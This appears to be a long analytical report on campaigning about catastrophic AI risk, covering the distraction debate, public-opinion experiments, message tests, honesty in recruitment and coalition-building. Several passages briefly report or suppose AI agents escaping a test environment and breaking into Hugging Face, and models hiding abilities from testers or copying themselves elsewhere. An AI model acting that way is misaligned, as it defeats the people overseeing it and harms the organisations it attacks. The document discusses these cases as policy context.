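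Some critics blame AI companies more than campaigners. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this argument from an editorial in *Nature*, remarks by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and similar sources. On this account, talk of extinction makes AI look powerful, which attracts investment. It also lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while asking to regulate themselves, and helps companies steer the debate towards the future, so that politicians write bills about systems that don't exist yet.

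They find little evidence for any of this. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that better than talk of extinction does. Executives have also dominated policy discussions in the tobacco and energy industries, usually by playing risks down. Their argument that OpenAI can't have been using existential risk as a distraction is weaker. It relies on whistleblowers' accusations that OpenAI stopped employees from raising safety concerns with regulators, but a company could easily do that while also using existential risk as a distraction. They also concede that some measures compete, since cleaning bias out of training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. The paper isn't neutral, since Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

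At least one company has used the distraction argument for its own purposes. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out more immediate problems. Meta was developing advanced models, so rules about future models would have applied to it.

### Three experiments with 10,800 people

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested whether the effect occurs in individuals. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they couldn't choose convenient ones afterwards.

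Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in tone.

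In February, the participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately about likelihood within ten years and about impact. In June they asked all three questions. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the ratings.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
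|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
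| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses. Even if none were true, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so the adjusted values allow for the number of tests.

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms, and in February they increased it. In May, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, and the adjusted P value narrowly missed the threshold for significance. This drop did not recur in the June experiment. Based on the published figures, the true effect in June was probably between −0.2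 and +0.4, so a drop as large as the one in May is unlikely, but a very small one is still possible.

Whatever they had read, people in the June experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. But they rated the impact of the two as roughly equal, which is strange if one of them is the end of humanity. Perhaps many of them rated immediate harms so high that the scale left no room to rate existential ones higher, or perhaps they weren't picturing literal extinction.

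The experiments test a narrow version of the crowding-out claim. Participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, but critics are worried about years of coverage. Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could be very concerned about all of them, whereas salience is about which risks people put first. The control group read nothing, so the results can't separate the effect of reading about extinction from the effect of reading about AI in general. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. That claim fits the data better than the flat denial in the research article's title.

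### Worry is cheap and officials' time is not

The "finite pool of worry" is psychologists' name for the idea that people can only worry about so much. The coronavirus pandemic was an unusually good test because a huge new worry arrived within weeks. Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same British people in April 2019 and June 2020 and found that their concern about climate change had barely changed. Sisco and colleagues found in 2023 that people who worried more about the virus also tended to worry more about the climate, but that attention to climate change, judged by measures such as Twitter posts, fell as attention to the virus rose. So a new worry seems to draw attention away from an older one without making people less worried about it.

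Institutions have much firmer limits on their attention than individuals do. A person can fear both deepfakes and extinction, but a regulator with 20 investigators has to choose what to investigate. Hoes and Gilardi's results, however solid, therefore can't show whether donors, officials and summit organisers shifted their attention from one risk to the other.

Biden's executive order of October 2023 is the best evidence that warnings about extinction didn't crowd out other AI risks. Its drafters had help from RAND and worked when interest in extinction was at its height, but they still included bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Buolamwini herself called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference in the second half of that year, although introducing a bill takes far less effort than passing one.

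Grants followed a similar pattern. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, so its annual support almost quadrupled. Ford's annual support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose by about two-thirds. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. However, these grants came within months of the CAIS statement, and donors may take a year or more to change their priorities.

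Critics have a better case about summits. At Bletchley Park, the organisers held four roundtables on risks. Three dealt with subjects close to catastrophic risk, and one had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The organisers answered that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable because a global meeting suits global dangers, just as climate summits concentrate on warming and leave air pollution to others. That explains the choice, but present harms still got less time on the agenda.

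The British testing institute is another example for the critics. In February 2025 ministers replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This was an explicit decision about staff time, but it's less clear that outreach about extinction caused it. Ministers wanted more work on crime and cyberattacks, and they were trying to get on with a new American administration that disliked research on bias. In the same month, the Paris summit dropped "Safety" from its title and gave much of its programme to work, culture and public services, so any shift in the summit agenda towards catastrophic risk in 2023 had reversed within 15 months.

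Search data were also mixed. In late 2023, a researcher in AI governance fitted a simple statistical model to test whether interest in extinction reduced interest in other AI topics. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they normally vary), searches about copyright fell by 0.3 and searches about AI ethics by 0.1, while searches about the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3. For most of the other topics, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. The estimates depend on the assumption that no unmeasured event affected several topics at once, which is unlikely because new models kept coming out that year.

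All this evidence shows that work on present harms grew after 2023, but none of it tests the critics' claim that this work would have grown more without the talk of extinction. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials' time for AI tripled, while the share for present harms fell from 80% to 50% and the rest went to catastrophic risk. Present harms would have received nearly twice as much time as before, despite their smaller share. Whether that counts as crowding out depends on why the total grew. If warnings about extinction were part of the reason, researchers who study bias may have gained from them overall.

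### When present harms displace catastrophic risk

Attention to more immediate harms can also displace attention to catastrophic risks. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He said that bill could burden the state's AI companies and did not cover smaller, specialised models that might prove just as disruptive. Swoboda and colleagues cite this as evidence that fear of extinction had not taken over lawmaking.

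Nothing suggests that Newsom would have signed the catastrophic-risk bill if the deepfake bills had not existed. Large AI companies had lobbied against it, and a rule against fake videos costs them very little by comparison. A year later he signed a milder law that requires developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

Other AI issues are more likely to displace catastrophic risk when a politician wants credit for doing something about AI in general. According to Boston 25 News, Americans are about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. A legislator who has voted to limit data centres or retrain lorry drivers can tell worried constituents that she has acted, and few of them will ask about loss of control. This is a version of Leicht's warning that politicians will pass whichever AI law is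 easiest. Campaigners on catastrophic risk therefore have a reason to be careful about drawing attention to "AI" without saying which AI problem they mean.

Some laws address both current harms and catastrophic risks, which leaves advocates less to fight over. Incident reporting can reveal both a chatbot that encourages suicide and a model that escapes its test environment. In the 2025 Senate vote, people defending child safety and musicians' rights also protected states' power to legislate on catastrophic risk.

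### Campaigns or incidents?

AI's place in the autumn 2026 polls followed months of advertising and election spending by campaigners. It also followed the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. By the time AP-NORC did its poll, even the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Any of these events could have alarmed people who had never seen the campaigners' advertisements.

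Incidents seem to draw more public attention to AI risk than campaigns do, though the two aren't really separate causes. Searches for "AI regulation" rose after the news of Adam Raine's death but not after the appeals of 2023. But when AI agents break into a company, journalists call people whose names they know to explain why it matters. Campaigners also schedule more protests and raise more money after an incident, so their activity and public concern rise together even if the activity achieves nothing. Faster progress in AI also produces both more incidents and more campaigners.

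*More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers worried in 2026 that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Worry about this present harm grew while catastrophic risk was in the news, which is a little more evidence against crowding out. The figures don't show what caused the increase. Workers may have heard a campaign, read about layoffs or watched a chatbot do part of their work.

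A field experiment could separate the effects of campaigns from those of incidents. Researchers would pair local media markets with similar voters and toss a coin to decide which market in each pair gets advertisements or meetings. Each month, they would ask the same people in every market an open question, such as "What is the most important problem facing the country?" News of an incident, such as a break-in, would reach both markets in a pair, so any lasting difference between them would come from the campaign.

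The design could also test whether outreach changes how people react to an incident. Charbel-Raphael's point about preparing officials before a crisis may apply to voters too. If it does, the two markets would look almost the same in a quiet month and differ after the next break-in, so a survey taken only in the quiet month could miss the campaign's value.

To detect a rise from 10% to 12% in the share who name AI, such an experiment would need about 3,800 respondents in each group, and more in practice because people in the same market resemble each other. An ordinary national poll of 1,100 people would miss an effect that size. Still, a group with $8 million for advertisements in five states could have afforded the experiment. The group would only have had to delay the advertisements in some randomly chosen areas.

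None of this would show whether salience changes policy. To learn that, researchers would also have to follow legislators, and there are far fewer of them to study.

### If the disaster does not come

Campaigners who succeed in raising alarm may lose credibility if the catastrophe does not happen. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would misuse it to produce fake text. It released the model nine months later and reported no strong evidence of misuse. Sceptics have cited this case ever since when companies describe a new model as dangerous.

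The more confident a failed prediction was, the more credibility the people who made it should lose. An official in 2026 might think the campaigners and the sceptics are equally likely to be right. The sceptics put the chance of a catastrophe by 2036 at 1%. If the campaigners said 5% and nothing happens, the official should still give them a 49% chance of having been right, because both sides thought a catastrophe was unlikely. If they said 50%, that figure should fall to 34%, and if they said 95%, to about 5%. A campaign that repeats the median researcher's estimate therefore risks almost none of its credibility, while one that announces near-certain death by a given date risks nearly all of it.

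MIRI's position is harder to evaluate. Its leaders say that superhuman AI would very probably kill everyone if somebody built it with anything like present techniques. If nobody has built it by 2036, the prediction won't have failed, because its condition won't have been met. But voters who forget the condition may still conclude that MIRI was wrong.

Real audiences are less forgiving than the imaginary official, and they don't judge each organisation separately. When the date one campaigner predicted for a disaster passes without one, a legislator may trust all campaigners less, including those who never gave a date. Research on weather warnings suggests that this loss of trust can be deadly. In 2009, the economists Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms.

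Successful prevention also looks like a false alarm. Programmers around the world worked for years before 1 January 2000 to correct software that stored the year as two digits. Very little went wrong that night, and many people decided that the danger had been exaggerated. If governments slowed AI development and no catastrophe followed, sceptics would say that this danger had been exaggerated too, and campaigners could not show what would have happened without the slowdown. By then, voters would have noticed what they had given up for the slowdown, and Downs expected them to lose interest at that stage.

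A 5% chance of extinction is worth warning about even if the warning may turn out to be a false alarm. But the risk of false alarms favours warnings that people can check before the catastrophe. For example, a campaigner might predict that within two years a company will lose control of an AI system for more than a week, or that a model will conceal an ability from its testers. She would then gain or lose credibility while there was still time for it to matter.

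## Whether to talk about extinction or familiar harms

Campaigners who fear extinction can say so, or they can start with dangers that people already worry about, such as lost jobs and chatbots that harm children. Yudkowsky and Soares warn of extinction in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Trippenbach and colleagues worry about extinction too, but they doubt that the public will ever mobilise over it. They recommend that campaigners recruit people through their concerns about jobs and children, then use that public pressure to win laws that also make a catastrophe less likely.

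Talking about familiar harms could motivate people without leading to laws that reduce the risk of extinction. For example, a movement of angry parents might win an age limit for chatbots and then stop campaigning.

### Why extinction might put people off

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that reminders of death make people defensive. They rely on terror management theory, which holds that thoughts of one's own death cause anxiety, and that people relieve it by clinging to their existing beliefs and their good opinion of themselves. On this view, people who hear that AI will kill everyone may dismiss the warning to feel better. People who already work on AI safety would tend to miss this, because the same warning moved them to act.

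The evidence for this is thin. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no experiments showing the effect with messages about AI. The theory is also contested. In the Many Labs 4 project (2022), researchers at about 20 laboratories repeated one of the theory's classic experiments and didn't find the effect. People also don't avoid every thought of mass death. In a 2023 survey that Wilson cites, 42% of Americans picked nuclear war as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 4% picked AI.

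Trippenbach and colleagues themselves credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with changing public opinion. They say it succeeded because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That's plausible, but if familiarity was enough to make the film work, thoughts of death can't have been much of an obstacle.

People who reject the warning also give more ordinary reasons. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* looked at the 26% of respondents who disagreed with the 2023 statement on extinction. The most common theme, which 36% of them mentioned, was that other priorities, particularly climate change, mattered more. Fear could explain some of those answers, since people rarely say they dismissed something because it frightened them, but the answers also make sense without it.

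The next argument is that people misjudge exponential growth. Suppose the length of the tasks an AI system can complete doubles every four months. After three years, it will have doubled nine times, to 512 times the original length. Someone who saw the first doubling and expected the same absolute increase every four months would predict tasks only ten times as long. Trippenbach and colleagues think this misjudgment makes scenarios such as *AI 2027*, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, feel unrealistic to most readers.

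Psychologists have found this bias many times, even in highly educated people, but it explains less about attitudes to AI than it seems to. In the survey that Wilson cites, 67% of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people, yet 72% worried about AI little or not at all. At least 39% must therefore have held both views, which means they had already accepted the conclusion that the bias is supposed to keep people from believing. The bias should also lead people to underestimate future job losses, so it is a weak reason to talk about jobs instead.

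A better argument for talking about familiar harms is that people engage more with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Films depict one, but they also make it look like fiction. A parent can easily imagine a child confiding in a chatbot, which is consistent with the jump in searches after Adam Raine's death.

However, making a message personal doesn't guarantee that it works. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) gave parents either a letter about climate change written as if by their own child in the future, a letter from a future stranger, or a factual report. Neither letter measurably increased donations or support for climate policies more than the report did, and the child's letter did no better than the stranger's. Parents have already heard a lot about climate change, so a newer subject might give different results.

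It also seems possible to make a future danger vivid. In another experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read short stories about AI harms. Stories about a single victim raised their concern slightly more than stories based on statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story, and the only one about an invented event, described a victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. However, a nerve agent is much easier to picture than human extinction.

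### The test of 18 messages

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested their advice on 1,063 Americans in an online survey. The project brought together Seismic, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The team wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages.

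Researchers call this best-worst scaling, or MaxDiff. It avoids a common problem with ratings, which is that people call everything important. In its simplest form, a message's score is the number of times people picked it as best, minus the number of times they picked it as worst, divided by the number of times they saw it. The survey showed each message about 3,540 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18). Suppose, to invent an example, that people picked one message as best 1,200 times and as worst 600 times:

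(1,200 − 600) ÷ 3,540 ≈ +0.17

If people had chosen at random, they would have picked it about 885 times each way, and it would have scored zero. Scores can range from −1 to +1.

| Theme | Result | Who responded relatively well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | Also high, and the most consistent across its three messages | People aged 65 and over; women |
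| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters; the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | More often worst than best | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often worst than best, mainly because of one message | People aged 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest average | People aged 18 to 24, who still put it fourth of six |

The unpopular mental health message was "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme would have averaged about zero. One badly chosen message can evidently pull down the average of a theme with only three, so the order of the themes in the middle of the table is not very reliable. Bad luck is a less likely explanation for the results on existential risk, which did poorly in almost every group.

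The scores show only how the messages compare with one another. Every question produces one best and one worst message, so the 18 scores must average about zero. One theme has to finish first and another last, whether the messages persuade many people or nobody. To find out whether a message about extinction has any effect, the researchers would have had to compare people who read it with people who read nothing about AI.

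A message can also win because people already agree with it. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten people in Britain worry about AI's economic effects and six in ten expect it to eliminate more jobs than it creates. These people may approve of another warning about jobs without changing what they think or do.

Respondents chose the message most likely to make them act, but the researchers didn't test this by asking them to do anything. The focus groups gave some reason to doubt that they would act. People cared deeply about their jobs, but they rarely saw losing one as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. The researchers were also campaigners, testing their own strategy with messages they had chosen.

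The result for weapons of mass destruction fits Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion badly. Messages about these weapons scored higher than messages about inequality, even though an AI-designed plague that killed millions would be a catastrophe. They suggest that worries about global security had raised the scores for weapons. Even so, the test is much better evidence against talking about extinction than against talking about catastrophe.

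### Tests of what people do

Social Change Lab's funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a "mobilization gap" in which most people worry about AI but hardly anyone joins anything. To measure action as well as opinion, the lab planned to show different AI harms to randomly chosen groups of people and record what they did next, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign.

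Its preregistered British trial, published in March 2026, had 3,467 participants. Human extinction again ranked last. On an index of how well each harm mobilised people, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The American test had no environmental theme, so the two rankings can't be compared directly, but a campaigner who had read only the American one would have missed the most effective message in Britain. Job losses also seemed much less effective in Britain than in the American test.

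More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Measuring signatures makes the trial more informative than a survey of intentions, but the figure combines all the groups, so it doesn't show which harm led people to sign. If the trial had eight groups, as proposed, each contained about 430 people. That is enough to detect a gap of about nine percentage points between two groups' signing rates, but far too few to detect a gap of three. Signing a petition in an online study is also a small commitment, and many people who sign never do anything else.

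Critics of extinction messages sometimes cite the London march of 28 February 2026 as real-world evidence. PauseAI UK put the turnout at about 300 people and called it the largest protest ever to focus exclusively on AI's risks, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town got more than 1,800 signatures. But signing a petition takes far less time than marching through London. PauseAI also shared the march with Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns on existing harms, and says the two were represented in equal numbers, so familiar harms apparently drew no bigger a crowd than extinction did. The turnout is also uncertain, because a volunteer describing what seems to be the same march in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) wrote of "thousands".

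### When direct warnings persuade

Some people change their minds when somebody explains the danger to them properly. At Harvard in March 2026, Kestin and Soares gave the audience the same survey before and after an hour-long event. Soares gave a 13-minute talk, Kestin put objections to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

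Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject gave a higher estimate afterwards, and none gave a lower one. None of the ten self-described experts gave a higher estimate, so the event did not persuade them. Two gave a lower one, which is too few to show that experts find the argument weak.

This audience was not representative of the general public. People had chosen to attend an evening event about a book on human extinction, and before Soares spoke, their median estimate was about ten times that of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey. The Harvard question also included the assumption that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the estimates. Forty people answered the first questionnaire but not the second, and if unimpressed people were more likely to skip it, the shift would look bigger than it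 was. Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers. Nobody tested whether the new opinions lasted a month or led anyone to act.

Wilson ran a much shorter test, in which 100 Americans each spent about three minutes reading one of four explainers on catastrophic risk and answering questions. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned, and about 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. A story about people gradually losing control of AI raised concern the most, by an average of 1.88 on a scale from −1 to 3. An explanation of why machines might pursue their goals too literally raised it the least, by 1.24. With only 25 readers for each explainer, that difference could easily be due to chance.

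His figures are probably too high. He asked people whether the reading had changed their minds instead of measuring their views before and after. The questionnaire offered three degrees of "more concerned" and only one of "less concerned", which hints at the answer he hoped for. He had no control group that read about something else, and 20 of the 100 participants were his friends and family. The pilot is useful mainly for choosing which explainer to test next. Hoes and Gilardi's much larger experiments, which had a control group, found a much smaller effect.

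These results contradict the message tests less than they first appear to, because the direct warning seems to work best where there is time to explain it. Someone who sits through an hour's argument, or is paid to read a page, has already given the speaker her attention, unlike someone scrolling past an advertisement. ControlAI also talks openly about extinction, but its audience is legislators who get a private briefing. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* lists two House of Lords debates in January 2026 among the campaign's results.

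Campaigners can also combine the two messages. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they heard it. The script began with jobs, children, privacy and data centres, moved on to future catastrophes and finished with proposed laws. In July, the section on catastrophes cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives didn't. By the August sessions, the researchers had replaced those warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like fearmongering now seemed plausible to them.

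The improvement may not all be due to Hugging Face, because Engagious didn't assign people to the two scripts at random and changed other things at the same time. In the new script, for example, it openly admitted that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it dehumanises them. Engagious also never tested the opposite order, with catastrophe first. But the result fits the argument about personal experience, and it suggests that the argument has weakened since Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025. They said that a runaway AI had no precedent, but campaigners can now cite Hugging Face as a small one.

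### Is it honest to recruit people on jobs?

A campaigner who is worried about extinction but talks to lorry drivers about self-driving lorries may seem to be tricking them. One commenter on an online essay in favour of starting with familiar harms wrote that extinction risk was "massively overblown" and refused to join any movement that was only about that, but would happily join one about harms that are visible now. The strategy is designed to attract such people, and they would be the angriest if they later discovered that the organisers were motivated by extinction risk.

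But leaving out one's main reason is not usually a lie. Suppose a mayor wants a bypass mainly because a factory asked for it, but tells residents that it will reduce traffic outside the school. She has given them a real but secondary reason if she believes this and would count it in the bypass's favour regardless of the factory's request. But she has deceived them if she knows the traffic will stay the same, even if the bypass is good for the town.

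By the same standard, a campaigner who thinks chatbots harm some children, and would want rules about it even if extinction were impossible, can honestly campaign on child safety. If she expects AI to create as many jobs as it destroys, she can't honestly warn of mass unemployment, even if that message tests well. In the British trial, the most effective message was about environmental damage, but some people who fear a catastrophe think the complaints about data centres' water use are mistaken. They would have to give up the most effective message or say something they don't believe.

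A campaigner who gives a true but secondary reason can still mislead people if she lets them think it is her only one. She can avoid this fairly easily by stating her main worry on her website and to anyone who asks. She also has to avoid misrepresenting what her supporters agreed to. If 10,000 people sign a petition on child safety and she tells a minister that 10,000 people want to halt AI development, she has deceived both the minister and the people who signed.

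Trippenbach and colleagues published their whole strategy, so they can't be accused of hiding anything. But an industry lobbyist can now quote it and call any campaign about jobs a front for something else. That would most hurt a campaign that had kept quiet about extinction, because the lobbyist would be revealing a secret. An organisation that already says on its website that it worries about both jobs and extinction has much less to fear.

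Elmore thinks people have a right to know about a danger that others are imposing on them, and campaigners don't fully satisfy that right just by being honest about their motives. Someone who signs a petition about deepfakes, and hears about nothing else, learns nothing about the risk of extinction. A campaign can start with deepfakes and still meet its duty to inform people, but only if it gets to extinction later.

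Campaigners who talk only about extinction are tempted to exaggerate, because a frightening story raises concern even if it is inaccurate, and so does an inflated probability. One reader of the single-victim experiment objected that greater concern is good only if people have also understood something true.

### What laws on familiar harms can do

Trippenbach and colleagues expect anger about chatbots and suicide to produce one of two kinds of law. Politicians might require testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could later cover catastrophic risks. Or they might settle for age limits and symbolic bans that calm the public and change little else. Trippenbach and colleagues say the outcome depends on whether campaigners keep pushing after the first success.

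Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, barred under-18s from open-ended conversations after lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. An age limit like this may save lives, but it only restricts who can talk to a finished product. It doesn't affect how a company trains its next model, how capable that model is or who monitors it before release. A company could follow the rule and still lose control of a model it hadn't released.

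Independent audits are much more promising, because they let outsiders inspect a company. In July 2026, Illinois adopted the first American requirement for annual independent audits of advanced AI developers. Even if a legislature introduces audits to protect children, it has to create a right to see company records, penalties for companies that refuse, and a supply of trained auditors. All of these would be useful if it later wanted to check for catastrophic risks.

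Tests for familiar harms would not carry over to catastrophic ones. An auditor can check whether a chatbot encourages suicide by sending it thousands of messages written as if by teenagers. Checking whether a model would hide its abilities or copy itself onto another computer requires access before its release, the software tools it would be able to use, and people who know what to look for. Legislators responding to bereaved parents may not provide for any of that. Campaigners concerned about catastrophe would therefore need the law to cover unreleased models, or at least to let the regulator add new tests.

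Britain's Online Safety Act shows how a law prompted by one harm can come to cover others. After 14-year-old Molly Russell died in 2017, her father campaigned about the self-harm material Instagram had shown her. The act Parliament eventually passed covers far more than self-harm, and ministers can add priority offences without a new act. The government has since extended it to AI chatbots. So far, however, the additions have addressed other familiar harms, such as fake intimate images, rather than loss of control over AI.

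Trippenbach and colleagues go too far when they call mobilisation on everyday harms necessary. California's 2025 law on the largest models and New York's RAISE Act both address catastrophic risk directly, and both passed without a mass movement about jobs. But these laws mostly require companies to disclose information, and stronger ones may well need more public pressure.

The right message also depends on the policy a campaign wants. Engagious found that people supported six measures, including government testing, incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. A campaign for incident reporting can therefore leave extinction out and lose very little. MIRI can't leave it out when arguing for its proposed shutdown. Someone who worries only about her job would gain more from retraining or a tax on AI companies than from a shutdown,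 and no government will stop developing advanced AI to protect children from chatbots. A campaign for a halt has to convince people of the danger that would justify one, even though that is the hardest thing to convince them of.

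## Choosing collaborators

A group that campaigns on jobs soon meets trade unions, and one that campaigns on chatbots and children soon meets bereaved parents. Each group then has to decide whether and how closely to work with them.

The loosest alliance is an agreement on one policy demand. Each partner may want the measure for its own reasons, and they owe each other nothing once the campaign ends. The opponents of the 2025 ban on state AI laws mostly worked like this. A shared statement of principles covers more subjects but commits the partners to less, because signing it doesn't oblige anybody to act. A standing organisation has staff, money and a committee that sets its priorities. It can respond to a new bill within days, unlike a list of signatories, but the committee can also decide that another problem matters more.

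For a campaign on catastrophic risk, four questions largely decide whether an ally helps:

1. Do the asks overlap? A shared worry isn't enough. A union that wants money for retraining and a campaign that wants a halt to AI development may both fear AI without supporting the same bill.
2. Whom does the ally bring or repel? An ally that wins over three senators and drives away five has hurt the bill, however many members it has.
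3. Who can change the agenda? If every partner has a vote, newcomers can outvote the founders. If one partner pays for everything, the others may have no real say.
4. What happens when interests part? This often comes up when a legislator offers one partner what it wants and the other nothing.

The table gives rough answers for six possible allies in the United States.

| Ally | Where the asks overlap | Whom it brings or repels | Who sets its agenda | When interests part |
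|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unions | Human control over decisions at work | Bring organised members and many Democrats; may repel pro-business Republicans | Leaders who answer to members | An employer guarantees jobs |
| Child-safety groups | Testing before release; legal liability | Bring parents and legislators of both parties; repel few | Founders, often bereaved parents | A law covers only chatbots |
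| Opponents of data centres | Slower growth in computing power | Bring local voters of both parties; repel construction unions | Residents of each town | The company builds elsewhere |
| Religious groups | Human control; no replacement of people | Bring many conservatives; may repel secular progressives | Clergy and denominations | The coalition takes a side on sex or family life |
| AI ethics researchers | Audits; transparency; liability | Bring evidence of existing harm; may repel Republicans who dislike research on bias | Researchers and their funders | A regulator can't afford to test for both bias and catastrophe |
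| AI company staff | Outside evaluators; ways to slow down together | Bring technical authority; repel people who distrust the companies | Staff, under pressure from employers | The ask threatens their employer or their shares |

Opponents of data centres are probably the hardest collaborators to decide on. They have plenty of public support, but when one town refuses a data centre, the developer usually builds it in another. Their campaigns would slow the growth of computing power only if they succeeded in many places at once. An AI risk campaign that works with them can also lose other allies, because construction unions often support data centres, which their members are paid to build.

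### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026 about 90 people met in a New Orleans hotel to agree on principles for AI. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that nobody knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had invited them and had already held a smaller trial meeting in Manhattan. Nguyen places the New Orleans meeting in early January, but the institute's event page, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), gives the dates as 26–28 January. The page lists people from the American Civil Liberties Union, the conservative Heritage Foundation, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints and Steve Bannon's show, as well as staff of MIRI, CAIS, Encode and PauseAI US.

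The institute left out the AI industry on purpose, although the event page lists Conjecture, a small company that works on AI safety. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures Program, told Nguyen that the companies' size and money had let their views dominate earlier events. The decision kept the large companies from changing the agenda, but it also meant that none of them promised anything. This was probably a small loss, judging by the 23 principles the institute drew up with the industry's help at a 2017 conference in Asilomar, California. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the principles, including one about cooperating to avoid cutting corners on safety, but went on to run competing companies.

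The guests in New Orleans agreed surprisingly quickly. Nguyen reports that 94% of them approved even the least popular position. The share who accepted the whole document could be lower, because different people may have objected to different principles. If five of the 90 guests objected to each of 33 principles, there would be 165 objections, enough for everyone in the room to dislike at least one. Such an even spread is unlikely, but scattered objections help explain why signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles.

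*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles in its final form, and the institute's press release, Hardin (2026), *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, gives the same number. Dawn reported 34, probably because the event page lists one principle, about companies describing their systems honestly, under two headings.

By a fairly generous count, ten of them bear directly on catastrophic risk.

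| Theme | Principles | Those that bear directly on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | All seven, including a conditional ban on superintelligence and a required off-switch |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | One, against AI that irreversibly limits humanity's options |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | None |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 | None |
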